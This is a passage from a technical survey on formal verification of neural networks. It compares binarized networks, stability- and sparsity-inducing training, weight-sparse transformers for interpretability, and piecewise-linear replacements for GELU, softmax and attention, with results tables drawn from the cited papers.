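Verifiable accuracy, the certified accuracy found by an exact solver, doubled with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack rose by less than 4 points, so it would have been a poor measure of the improvement.

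### Accuracy and speed against real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard compared their binarized networks with real-valued networks of the same architecture that Xiao and colleagues trained in 2019 to be easy to verify. Each cell gives the binarized network's result first and the real-valued network's second. Total time includes translating the network and image into a form the solver accepts.

| Setting | Network | Clean accuracy | Verifiable accuracy | Mean solve time | Mean total time |
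|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 97.44% / 98.68% | 89.29% / 94.33% | 0.0004 s / 0.49 s | 0.02 s / 5 s |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 97.46% / 98.95% | 91.68% / 95.6% | 0.0025 s / 0.27 s | 0.11 s / 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 94.31% / 97.33% | 66.42% / 80.68% | 0.0006 s / 2.78 s | 0.01 s / 7 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 96.36% / 97.54% | 77.59% / 59.6% | 0.0039 s / 37.45 s | 0.12 s / 204 s |
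| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 46.58% / 61.12% | 26.13% / 45.93% | 0.0013 s / 13.50 s | 0.03 s / 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 47.35% / 61.41% | 30.49% / 41.4% | 0.0097 s / 29.88 s | 0.18 s / 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 37.75% / 40.45% | 18.93% / 20.27% | 0.0014 s / 22.33 s | 0.03 s / 61 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 35.00% / 42.81% | 22.55% / 19.8% | 0.0090 s / 20.14 s | 0.18 s / 422 s |

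Verification, including translation, was 338 to 2,441 times faster for the binarized networks than for the real-valued ones. The times for the real-valued networks come from Xiao and colleagues' paper, so differences between machines account for some of the speedup, but probably not much.

Binarization lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 3 points on MNIST and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Jia and Rinard describe the verifiable accuracies as comparable in most cases, which is generous for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the binarized networks were 11 and 20 points behind. The binarized network had higher verifiable accuracy in two settings, but timeouts could explain both. On MNIST at 0.3, the solver timed out on 24.1% of images for the large real-valued network, so that network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 83.7%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the real-valued network's true robust accuracy could be as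 high as 25.2%.

Real-valued networks have since improved. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBENCH's IBP network had 20 points more clean accuracy than the large binarized network. Its certified accuracy was 24 points higher even when certified using only interval arithmetic, which takes little more computation than running the network. CTBENCH's network is about four times as large, which may explain part of the difference. Binarized networks still have the advantage that rounding errors cannot invalidate their proofs.

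Logical formulas can also express more complicated properties. Jia and Rinard verified a pair of MNIST networks that rejects an image unless both networks give it the same label. An attacker could make the pair agree on a wrong label for 17.21% of images, compared with 22.41% for the better network alone. The solver took 0.003 seconds per image on average.

### SMT solvers, integer programming and checked proofs

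SAT solvers cannot easily represent networks in which only some layers are binarized. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended Marabou, an SMT solver that verifies ReLU networks, to handle the sign function. SMT solvers combine logical search with arithmetic on real numbers. Marabou solves the linear parts of the network as a linear program and splits each undecided sign function into two cases, negative and non-negative.

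They tested an MNIST network with 220 neurons in six blocks and 90% accuracy. With eight processor cores and a limit of 5,000 seconds per query, Marabou solved 458 of 500 queries. They also trained a small XNOR-Net, a partly binarized design, on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. It had two convolutional layers, with three and two filters, and 70.97% accuracy. Marabou proved robustness for 138 of 300 queries, found counterexamples for 65, and timed out on the other 97 after two hours each. This flexibility therefore made verification much slower, even on very small networks.

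Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, represent each neuron as a 0-or-1 variable in a system of linear inequalities. Their largest MNIST network had 1,100 hidden neurons and an error rate of 2.32%. To speed up the search, they check the network layer by layer for neurons that no allowed perturbation can switch. This let them verify networks against larger perturbations than earlier integer-programming methods could within the same time limit.

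An exact method can still give a wrong answer if its software has a bug. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver that writes out each step of its proof, and a separate checker that they formally proved correct. During development, they found a bug that had made their solver draw incorrect conclusions. In a published set of 960 robustness queries, 125 had no counterexample, and the checker confirmed the proofs for 124 of these. When it didn't write proofs, the new solver was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS.

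They also estimated how many counterexamples exist, which is more informative when a network is not perfectly robust. Their tool adds random constraints that each rule out about half of the remaining counterexamples. If ten such constraints leave 30 counterexamples, the estimate is 30 × 2¹⁰, or 30,720. The tool produced checked estimates for 827 of the 960 queries, and each estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. The queries come from a 2019 study. Yang, Tan and colleagues describe the methods of that period as limited to toy-sized networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers.

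| Work | Largest network tested | Outcome on that network |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 2017 | Traffic signs, 3 layers of 1,000 neurons | Counterexamples only |
| Jia and Rinard, 2020 | CIFAR-10, about 62,000 hidden neurons | Every test image solved |
| Amir and colleagues, 2020 | MNIST, 220 neurons in six blocks | 458 of 500 queries solved |
| Kim and Luedtke, 2025 | MNIST, 1,100 hidden neurons | Tested on 10 images |

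Jia and Rinard's larger CIFAR-10 network is the largest binarized network for which any of these solvers has completed proofs. Its layers contain about 2.5 million weights, but training zeroed 85% to 98% of them. The traffic-sign network had over 4 million weights, but the solver found only counterexamples for it. For a network half as wide, the solver took 31 minutes to prove that no input could push the scores of two particular classes above 95% of the maximum at the same time.

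### Binarized classifiers on ImageNet

Other researchers binarize networks to save memory and energy, and usually test them on full-size ImageNet photographs. The table shows how the accuracy of these networks has changed. The first three are binarized versions of ResNet-18, with figures that Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020) collected in *ReActNet*.

| Year | Binarized network | Accuracy | Full-precision counterpart | Gap |
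|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | BNN | 42.2% | 69.3% | 27.1 points |
| 2016 | XNOR-Net | 51.2% | 69.3% | 18.1 points |
| 2018 | Bi-Real Net | 56.4% | 69.3% | 12.9 points |
| 2020 | ReActNet-A | 69.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| 2022 | BNext-18 | 68.4% | 69.6% | 1.2 points |
| 2022 | BNext-L | 80.57% | – | – |
| 2026 | BinaryViT with BiTE | 60.02% | – | – |

XNOR-Net multiplies each group of binary weights by a real-valued scaling factor. These factors helped less on AlexNet, an older network, raising accuracy from 41.8% to 44.2% according to *1 bit is all we need* (2025). Bi-Real Net added shortcuts that carry real values past each binarized layer. Liu and colleagues started from a compact network with such shortcuts that reached 61.1% accuracy. Letting each channel learn its own threshold and reshape its output added about 7 points, and training the network to imitate a real-valued one added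 about 1 more.

BNext, described in *Join the High Accuracy Club on ImageNet with A Binary Neural Network* (Guo, Bethge and colleagues, 2022), was the first binarized network to exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet. Its 1.2-point gap to ResNet-18 probably understates how much binarization reduces accuracy. BNext's training used several full-precision teachers and modern data augmentation. The accuracy given for ResNet-18 is close to the 2020 figure, which suggests that its training did not use them.

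None of the later results here exceeds BNext's accuracy. In *BD-Net*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) binarized a kind of convolution common in very small networks, aiming for high accuracy with few operations. In *Beyond a Single Sign*, Gupta, Yayla and Kumar (2026) introduced BiTE, which compares each activation with several thresholds instead of one. In a single run on a binarized vision transformer, BiTE raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.06 points to 60.02%, more than 20 points below BNext-L.

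### Whether exact solvers can check the accurate networks

The methods that closed the accuracy gap mostly did so by letting real values back into the network.

| Network | Parts that are not binary |
|---|---|
| XNOR-Net | Scaling factors for weights and activations |
| Bi-Real Net | Scaling factors, real-valued shortcuts |
| ReActNet | First and last layers, shortcuts, scaling factors for weights, reshaped activations |
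| BNext | 8-bit first and last layers, attention branch with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, shortcuts, reshaped activations |
| BinaryViT with BiTE | 32-bit inputs to one layer of each modified block |

Some of these parts still allow a counting encoding. Like batch normalization and ReActNet's learned thresholds, a fixed positive factor that multiplies a neuron's whole sum just before the sign function only moves the cutoff.

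Shortcuts are a bigger obstacle because they keep the scaled sum and add it to sums from other layers. The next neuron might then depend on 0.7 times one count plus 0.2 times another, so the number of matching inputs no longer determines its output. ReActNet also multiplies negative values by a learned slope, which adds a case for the solver to handle at each neuron. *FracBNN* (2020) identifies ReActNet's floating-point input layer as a further limitation. A SAT formula can represent whole-number arithmetic bit by bit, but Jia and Rinard note that this usually makes the formula very complex.

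An SMT solver could in principle handle shortcuts and learned slopes, since both are piecewise linear. But BNext also multiplies activations by other activations, which is not a piecewise linear operation, so Amir and colleagues' method does not cover it. Even for the simpler XNOR-Net design, their solver timed out on a third of the queries for a network with only five filters.

Removing the real-valued parts would lower accuracy substantially. The original binarized ResNet-18, without scaling factors or shortcuts, reached 42.2% on ImageNet, although newer training methods might improve on that. The difference is also large on CIFAR-10, where Gupta and colleagues reached 92.06% with a binarized ResNet-18, while Jia and Rinard's larger network reached 67.46% when trained without attacks or the cutoff penalty. Input size adds to the difficulty, since a standard ImageNet input has 49 times as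 many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image. Yang, Tan and colleagues name large binarized vision and language models as a future target for checked proofs, but none of the solvers here has yet verified a binarized ImageNet classifier.

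## Sparse weights and stable neurons

Jia and Rinard's binarized networks were quick to verify partly because training had set most of their weights to zero. Researchers have also tried to make real-valued networks sparse, in two senses. In a weight-sparse network, most weights are zero. In a network with few unstable neurons, most ReLU neurons stay on, or stay off, for every input in the set being checked. Weight sparsity depends only on the network, while the number of unstable neurons also depends on the image and the perturbation radius.

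### How each kind of sparsity shortens a proof

Many complete verifiers turn a network into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear inequalities in which some variables must equal 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. The program describes its output y = ReLU(z) with a 0-or-1 variable a and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · a
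- y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal z, so the neuron is on. If a is 0, the first and third force y to equal 0, so it is off. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which applies this method to power systems, notes that the program needs one such variable per ReLU neuron, and that fixing a neuron's state removes its variable.

A layer with 20 unstable neurons has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible on-off patterns, while a layer with 5 has 32. If each pattern takes a millisecond to check, the first layer takes 17.5 minutes and the second 0.03 seconds. The counts multiply across layers, so two layers with 20 unstable neurons each have about 1.1 trillion combined patterns. Verifiers rarely check every pattern, because good bounds can rule out many at once, but in the worst case the number of checks doubles with each added unstable neuron.

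Zero weights shorten the inequalities. In a fully connected layer with 500 inputs, each neuron's sum has 500 terms, or 25 if 95% of its weights are zero. This makes the linear programs smaller, but the number of activation patterns stays the same unless the bounds also tighten.

Sparse weights often lead to stable neurons. For example, if a neuron has 100 incoming weights of size 0.05 and each input can move by 0.1, its sum can move by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 in either direction. If the sum is 0.3 on the unmodified image, it ranges from −0.2 to 0.8, so the neuron can be on or off and is therefore unstable. With only 40 of those weights and the same starting value, the sum ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so the neuron is always on and therefore stable.

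### Training for ReLU stability

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues measured both effects on a small convolutional network. They started with adversarial training on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 and added one technique at a time.

| Training (each row adds a technique) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Mean solve time |
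|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on the total size of the weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| + setting weights below 0.001 to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + removing rarely switching neurons | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + ReLU-stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The verifier's time limit was an hour per image for the first network, which was tested on only 100 images, and two minutes per image for the others. The two weight-sparsity techniques made solving about 250 times faster and lowered clean accuracy by 0.18 points. The next technique finds neurons that are on, or off, for fewer than 10% of training images and fixes them in their usual state.

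The ReLU-stability loss penalises neurons whose bounds have opposite signs. For a neuron with lower bound l and upper bound u, it adds −tanh(1 + u · l) to the training loss. Bounds of 1 and 2 give −tanh(3), or about −1, while bounds of −3 and 1 give −tanh(−2), or about +0.96. Training can lower the loss by moving both bounds to the same side of zero. Xiao and colleagues compute the bounds with interval arithmetic, which overestimates the number of unstable neurons, so the loss penalises every truly unstable neuron.

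From the first row to the last, clean accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, but errors on the 10,000 test images rose from 83 to 132. The solve times also exclude building the linear program, which took 4 to 10 seconds per image on MNIST. With that time included, the stability loss reduced the total from at least 10 seconds to about 5, a much smaller gain than the 13-fold speedup in solving.

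A stronger stability loss sped up verification more but also lowered accuracy more. One network had 16% as many unstable neurons as a network trained without the loss and was 65 times faster to verify, but its clean accuracy was 1 percentage point lower.

On CIFAR-10 the drop in accuracy was larger. Each cell below gives the result for a network with sparse weights trained without the stability loss, then for one trained with it. The networks trained with the stability loss include the small real-valued networks that Jia and Rinard used for comparison.

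| Setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% / 98.68% | 95.12% / 95.13% | 91.58% / 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% / 98.10% | 93.14% / 93.14% | 86.45% / 89.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% / 97.33% | 91.64% / 92.05% | 77.99% / 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% / 61.12% | 51.58% / 49.92% | 45.53% / 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% / 40.45% | 31.28% / 26.78% | 7.09% / 20.27% |

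Verification became 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST but only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the network lost 10 points of clean accuracy and became easier to attack, but its certified accuracy almost tripled because the verifier finished more proofs within its two-minute limit. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons. Certified training was already ahead at 2/255, where the best network they cite, from Wong and colleagues, had 68.28% clean accuracy and 53.89% certified accuracy.

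### Training for consistent neuron behaviour

The ReLU-stability loss needs bounds for every neuron, and those bounds change with the radius. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids bounds by comparing each neuron's behavior on pairs of images. For each training image, a ten-step search finds a perturbed copy on which the neurons behave as differently as possible from the original. The loss falls as the neurons behave more similarly on the two images.

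Whether a neuron switches is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient, so Liu and colleagues use cosine similarity instead. They list the inputs to a layer's ReLUs for each image and measure the angle between the two lists. They give more weight to layers with fewer neurons, because restricting the large middle layers would reduce accuracy more. Cosine similarity is only a rough substitute, since the lists (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.9998 even though the second neuron has switched.

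To compare methods at similar accuracy, Liu and colleagues trained networks normally on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned them at a radius of 2/255. They ran αβ-CROWN on 200 test images with a limit of 180 seconds per image. The times below exclude images for which the verifier found a counterexample.

| Network | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Stable neurons | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
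| 0.17 million parameters | None | 77.6% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 178 s |
| | Consistency, mild | 75.0% | 33.0% | 46.3% | 87 s |
| | Consistency, strong | 69.0% | 46.0% | 77.6% | 38 s |
| | ReLU stability, strong | 69.3% | 44.5% | 60.9% | 44 s |
| 2.5 million parameters | None | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 184 s |
| | Consistency, mild | 83.3% | 1.0% | 5.6% | 177 s |
| | Consistency, strong | 77.0% | 25.6% | 80.1% | 126 s |
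| | ReLU stability, strong | 78.0% | 2.5% | 21.9% | 177 s |

For the small network, mild consistency training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and raised certified accuracy from almost zero to 33%. Training with the ReLU-stability loss gave only 1.5% certified accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

The larger network was harder to verify even though a higher share of its neurons were stable. About a fifth of its roughly 62,000 ReLU neurons were unstable, which still left about 12,000 unstable neurons per image. A fixed share of stable neurons therefore helps less as networks grow.

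More stability also stops improving certified accuracy after a point. In a separate test on the small network with 50 images, Liu and colleagues strengthened the consistency term in steps. Certified accuracy first rose from 0% to 34%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.0%. A still stronger term raised the share of stable neurons from 61% to 74% but lowered clean accuracy to 66.0% and certified accuracy to 32%.

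Liu and colleagues also report that consistency training matches or beats SABR with less compute, but their SABR networks were unusually poor. On MNIST at 0.1, theirs had 89.25% clean accuracy and the verifier certified 22% of 50 images, while the larger SABR network in CTBENCH had 99.08% clean accuracy and 98.40% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBENCH's SABR network had about the same clean accuracy as the large consistency-trained network, but its certified accuracy was 63.61%, compared with 25.6%. CTBENCH's network had several times as many parameters and its verifier had a longer time limit, but these probably explain only part of the difference. Certified training also leaves far fewer unstable neurons, at most a few per cent in CTBENCH's measurements at this radius.

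### Sparsifying a trained network

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, start from a finished network and look for sparser weights that behave the same way on a set of validation images. They process one layer at a time with a linear program, which minimises the total absolute size of the layer's weights and biases under three conditions for every validation image:

- Each neuron stays in its original on or off state.
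- Each neuron's value in the layer changes by no more than a chosen tolerance.
- The network still predicts the correct class.

Fixing every neuron's state makes the network linear on each image, so all three conditions are linear. Even with a tolerance of zero, the weights can still change, because a first-layer neuron on MNIST has 784 incoming weights and the 200 validation images are too few to determine them all.

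The table shows SafeDeep's results on 200 images for fully connected MNIST networks at a radius of 0.02, before and after sparsification with zero tolerance. SafeDeep is an incomplete verifier.

| Network | Share of images verified | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 50 neurons | 78% → 87.5% | 1.2 s → 0.7 s |
| 5 layers of 100 neurons | 45% → 86% | 36 s → 13 s |
| 8 layers of 200 neurons | 5.5% → 69% | 325 s → 140 s |

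Sparsifying these networks took between 40 seconds and about 10 minutes on a laptop, and Baninajjar and colleagues report that accuracy stayed in the same range. Their headline result, that the verifier proved robustness for up to 76 times as many images, comes from a setting where the count rose from 1 to 76.

The sparser networks were more robust as well as easier to verify. Baninajjar and colleagues ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on the original and sparse versions of the smallest network. For each of 200 images, they checked whether a perturbation could make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits. Marabou proved robustness in 41 of the 1,800 cases for the original network and in 1,237 for the sparse one. In 269 cases, the original network had a counterexample and the sparse network provably had none.

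On medical data, average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% for networks that detect epileptic seizures and rose from 91.5% to 92.0% for networks that detect irregular heartbeats. The validation set has to be large enough for the network. For a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, accuracy on MNIST fell from above 90% to about 80% at a tolerance of 30%.

Deleting the smallest weights worked less well. Baninajjar and colleagues tested nine published MNIST networks from which other researchers had pruned 10% to 90% of the weights this way, and none was easier to verify than the original. On the seizure data, this pruning helped somewhat, but matching the sparsity of the linear-program method reduced accuracy to 68.4%. A likely reason is that interval bounds depend on the sum of the absolute weights, which the linear program minimises directly. Small weights contribute little to that sum.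 If a neuron has ten weights of 1 and ninety of 0.01, deleting the ninety removes 90% of the connections but narrows the bounds by only 8%.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), pruning a robust network by setting small weights to zero lowered the provable upper limit on its error under attack. But increasing the pruned fraction from 0.8 to 0.9 raised the limit, probably because the network had become less robust.

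### Weight-sparse transformers

Language models have far too many neurons for these verifiers, but sparse weights might make them easier for people to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with almost all weights set to zero in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates attention layers, which copy information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

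Their models resemble GPT-2 and predict the next token in Python code that larger models had written. Most have eight layers. Gao and colleagues impose the limit on non-zero weights directly, in every training step:

1. Update all the weights with an ordinary optimiser.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
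3. Lower that fraction gradually over the first half of training, from all the weights to the target.

A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can become non-zero again if an update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. In most places in the network, the models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark, whichever matches the opening one. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that still does the task. The search switches off as many nodes (such as neurons and attention channels) as possible by freezing each at its average activation. It stops when the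 loss on the task reaches 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. A circuit's size is the number of non-zero weights between its remaining nodes.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

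Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues used this to predict an error outside the original task examples. They expected a long list to dilute the average, so that the model would close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The three circuits they interpreted by hand each took a researcher about a day, and they had picked tasks whose circuits looked simple.

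Smaller circuits are easier to explain, but an explanation is not a formal proof. Gao and colleagues measure average loss on examples of a task, whereas a verifier establishes a property for every input in a set. Freezing the other nodes at their averages is also a weak test, because it does not show what happens when those nodes take unusual values. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test that replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text. A verifier might be able to prove properties of such a small circuit in isolation, but extending the proof to the whole model would require bounding everything the remaining nodes could contribute. Understanding a mechanism may not be enough for safety either. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it is unclear whether current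 interpretability methods can deal with the most important ways AI systems fail.

### The capability-interpretability front and its compute cost

Gao and colleagues plot pretraining loss against average circuit size. With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. Widening the model without adding layers improves this trade-off across the whole range, so a wider model can have a lower loss at the same circuit size. If the number of non-zero weights stays fixed while the model widens, loss and circuit size both fall, because there are more possible connections to choose from and each neuron has fewer non-zero ones. Gao and colleagues have not yet managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

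Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because of hardware: an Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in units designed for dense blocks of numbers, but about 60 trillion in the general-purpose units that can skip scattered zeros. Many neurons also stop responding during training, which wastes more compute. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to reduce some of the extra compute, but they think networks with scattered zeros will probably never approach the efficiency of dense ones. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

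A scaling law for sparse training would express loss in terms of the number of non-zero weights, the share of weights that are zero and the amount of training data. Setting the share of zeros to 0 would then give the size of the dense model with the same loss. The estimate that sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense training allows only a rough version of this calculation. Gao and colleagues' software multiplies whole matrices, including the zeros, so compute grows with the total number of weights. If both models train on the same amount of text, the estimate implies that the sparse model has 100 to 1,000 times as many weights in total, including zeros.

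| Invented example | Total weights | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 10 million | 10 million |
| Equally capable sparse model, 100 times the compute | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Equally capable sparse model, 1,000 times the compute | 10 billion | 10 million |

If 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, each non-zero weight would be equivalent to between one and ten dense weights. It could be equivalent to more than one because its position also carries information. A sparse model with 1 billion weights, 1 million of them non-zero, would then be equivalent to a dense model with only 1 to 10 million. These figures are correct to an order of magnitude at best, because the lower compute estimate may apply to less sparse models.

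### Cheaper sparsity and single weights

Extracting sparse structure from an existing dense model could save most of the training compute. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace each weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices. This creates a layer of intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs, so researchers can search for circuits among these units.

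Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, then fine-tuned the non-zero values. They also trained a sparse model of the same size from scratch, with the same number of non-zero weights.

| Method | Training text | Non-zero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million tokens | 26.77 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, fine-tuned | 20.6 million tokens | 26.77 million | 3.44 |
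| Sparse training from scratch | 2.88 billion tokens | 26.77 million | 3.45 |

The fine-tuned factors matched the loss of sparse training with less than 1% of the text. The comparison excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so the saving applies only when a dense model already exists. Both models are also much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues, with about a third as many non-zero weights as the original matrices instead of a thousandth.

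The two methods needed circuits of broadly similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuits barely reduced its performance, or even improved it, while removing the factored model's circuits still hurt its performance. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, but did not convert the whole model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a person could understand single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To count as good, a rule had to apply to no more than half of all positions. Restoring the weight only at those positions had to recover at least 75% of the lost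 performance, while restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to keep working on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which share an architecture and training text. Sparse training increased the share of understandable weights about sixfold. Among weights with a large effect on the sparse models' predictions, roughly a quarter had a reliable rule for when the weight matters. But 85% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had no such rule, and such a rule does not explain what the weight computes.

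## Replacing smooth components with piecewise-linear ones

Sparse training removes connections from a transformer but leaves its operations unchanged, and several of those operations are not piecewise linear. Researchers have replaced or removed most of them one at a time, usually to save compute or make models easier to interpret. Their experiments also show how much accuracy a model loses with a piecewise-linear replacement.

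### Why smooth components are harder to verify

A ReLU has only two linear cases, so a verifier can handle it exactly. The following components cannot be divided exactly into a finite number of linear cases.

| Component | What it computes | Difficulty for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GELU and SiLU activations | Roughly x · σ(βx), where σ is the sigmoid function | Curved, and falls before it rises, so its minimum can lie inside the input range |
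| Gated activations, such as SwiGLU | One linear function of the input, times another that has passed through an activation | Multiplies two uncertain values |
| Softmax | The exponential of each score, divided by the sum of all the exponentials | Every output depends on every score |
| Attention | Queries times keys, then the resulting weights times values | Multiplies uncertain values twice |
| Layer normalisation | Each value minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation | Every output depends on every value, and the function is very steep when the values are nearly equal |

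Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If there are only two scores, each between −1 and 1, each weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. A verifier that bounds the weights separately has to allow for both being 0.88, which would make them add up to 1.76 instead of 1.

Layer normalisation can be close to a step function. With only two values, a and b, the first output is (a − b)/2 divided by |a − b|/2, which is +1 if a is larger and −1 if b is larger. A tiny change can therefore flip the output when a and b are nearly equal. In practice, layers normalise hundreds of values and add a small constant that smooths the jump. Batch normalisation avoids the problem because it is linear after training.

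Attention compares positions in a text or image by multiplying a query q from one position by a key k from another. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes how verifiers bound such products with planes. Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. The plane 1 + q − k is never below the product, but it is 4 too high at q = 1 and k = −1. The plane 1 − q + k is also never below the product. It is exact at that point but 4 too high at q = −1 and k = 1. The lower of the two planes at each point is never more than 1 too high.

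Liu and colleagues rewrite the lower of two planes as the first plane minus a ReLU of the difference between the planes. They do this because the lower of two planes is not a plane, and tracking both through every later operation would multiply the number of cases. The new form lets them use existing linear bounds for ReLU, which produce a weighted average of the two planes. They adjust the weights by gradient descent to tighten the final result.

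Splitting the problem helps less than it does for ReLU. Halving the ranges of both q and k gives four smaller boxes, and in each box the largest error of the two-plane bound falls from 1 to ¼. Further splits reduce the error but never eliminate it. A proof can still succeed if the network's margin is larger than the remaining error, but the number of boxes grows quickly when many products are uncertain.

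### ReLU in place of smooth and gated activations

Replacing GELU with ReLU in image networks lowers accuracy slightly or not at all. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that ImageNet accuracy stayed at 80.6% when the researchers switched from ReLU to GELU while developing ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. *SimA* (2022) tested the opposite swap on a softmax-free version of DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million parameters, and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points to 79.6%.

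Better training may remove even that loss. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) describes networks that compute an ordinary ReLU but use a smooth substitute for its slope when updating the weights, much as binarized networks do for the sign function. With one such substitute, a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet were both more accurate than the same networks with GELU.

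Gated activations are harder to give up. *GmNet* (2025) reports that adding a gate to ConvNeXt-Tiny raised ImageNet accuracy from 82.5% to 83.0% with the same compute and number of parameters (28.6 million). For language models, *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared gated and ungated layers at equal size by making the gated layers' hidden dimension a third smaller. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the gated versions were consistently better, with SwiGLU especially effective.

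One of Shazeer's variants, ReGLU, uses ReLU inside the gate but is not piecewise linear. If both linear functions return their input x, the output is ReLU(x) · x, which equals x² for positive x. A developer who wants a piecewise-linear layer therefore has to remove the gate instead of just changing its activation.

In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) trained a larger language model, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with each of ReLU, GELU and SiLU. The results, shown as graphs, were very similar. GELU or SiLU was sometimes slightly ahead, but they report that ReLU caught up with slightly longer training.

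They also put ReLU into pretrained models and fine-tuned them on 30 billion tokens, about 3% of the text used to train Llama. Average accuracy on nine language tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2% for Falcon 7B and from 68.4% to 67.1% for Llama 7B. Falcon's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 74.5% to 69.2%, while its score on trivia questions barely changed. Llama's feed-forward layers remained gated, so only Falcon's became piecewise linear.

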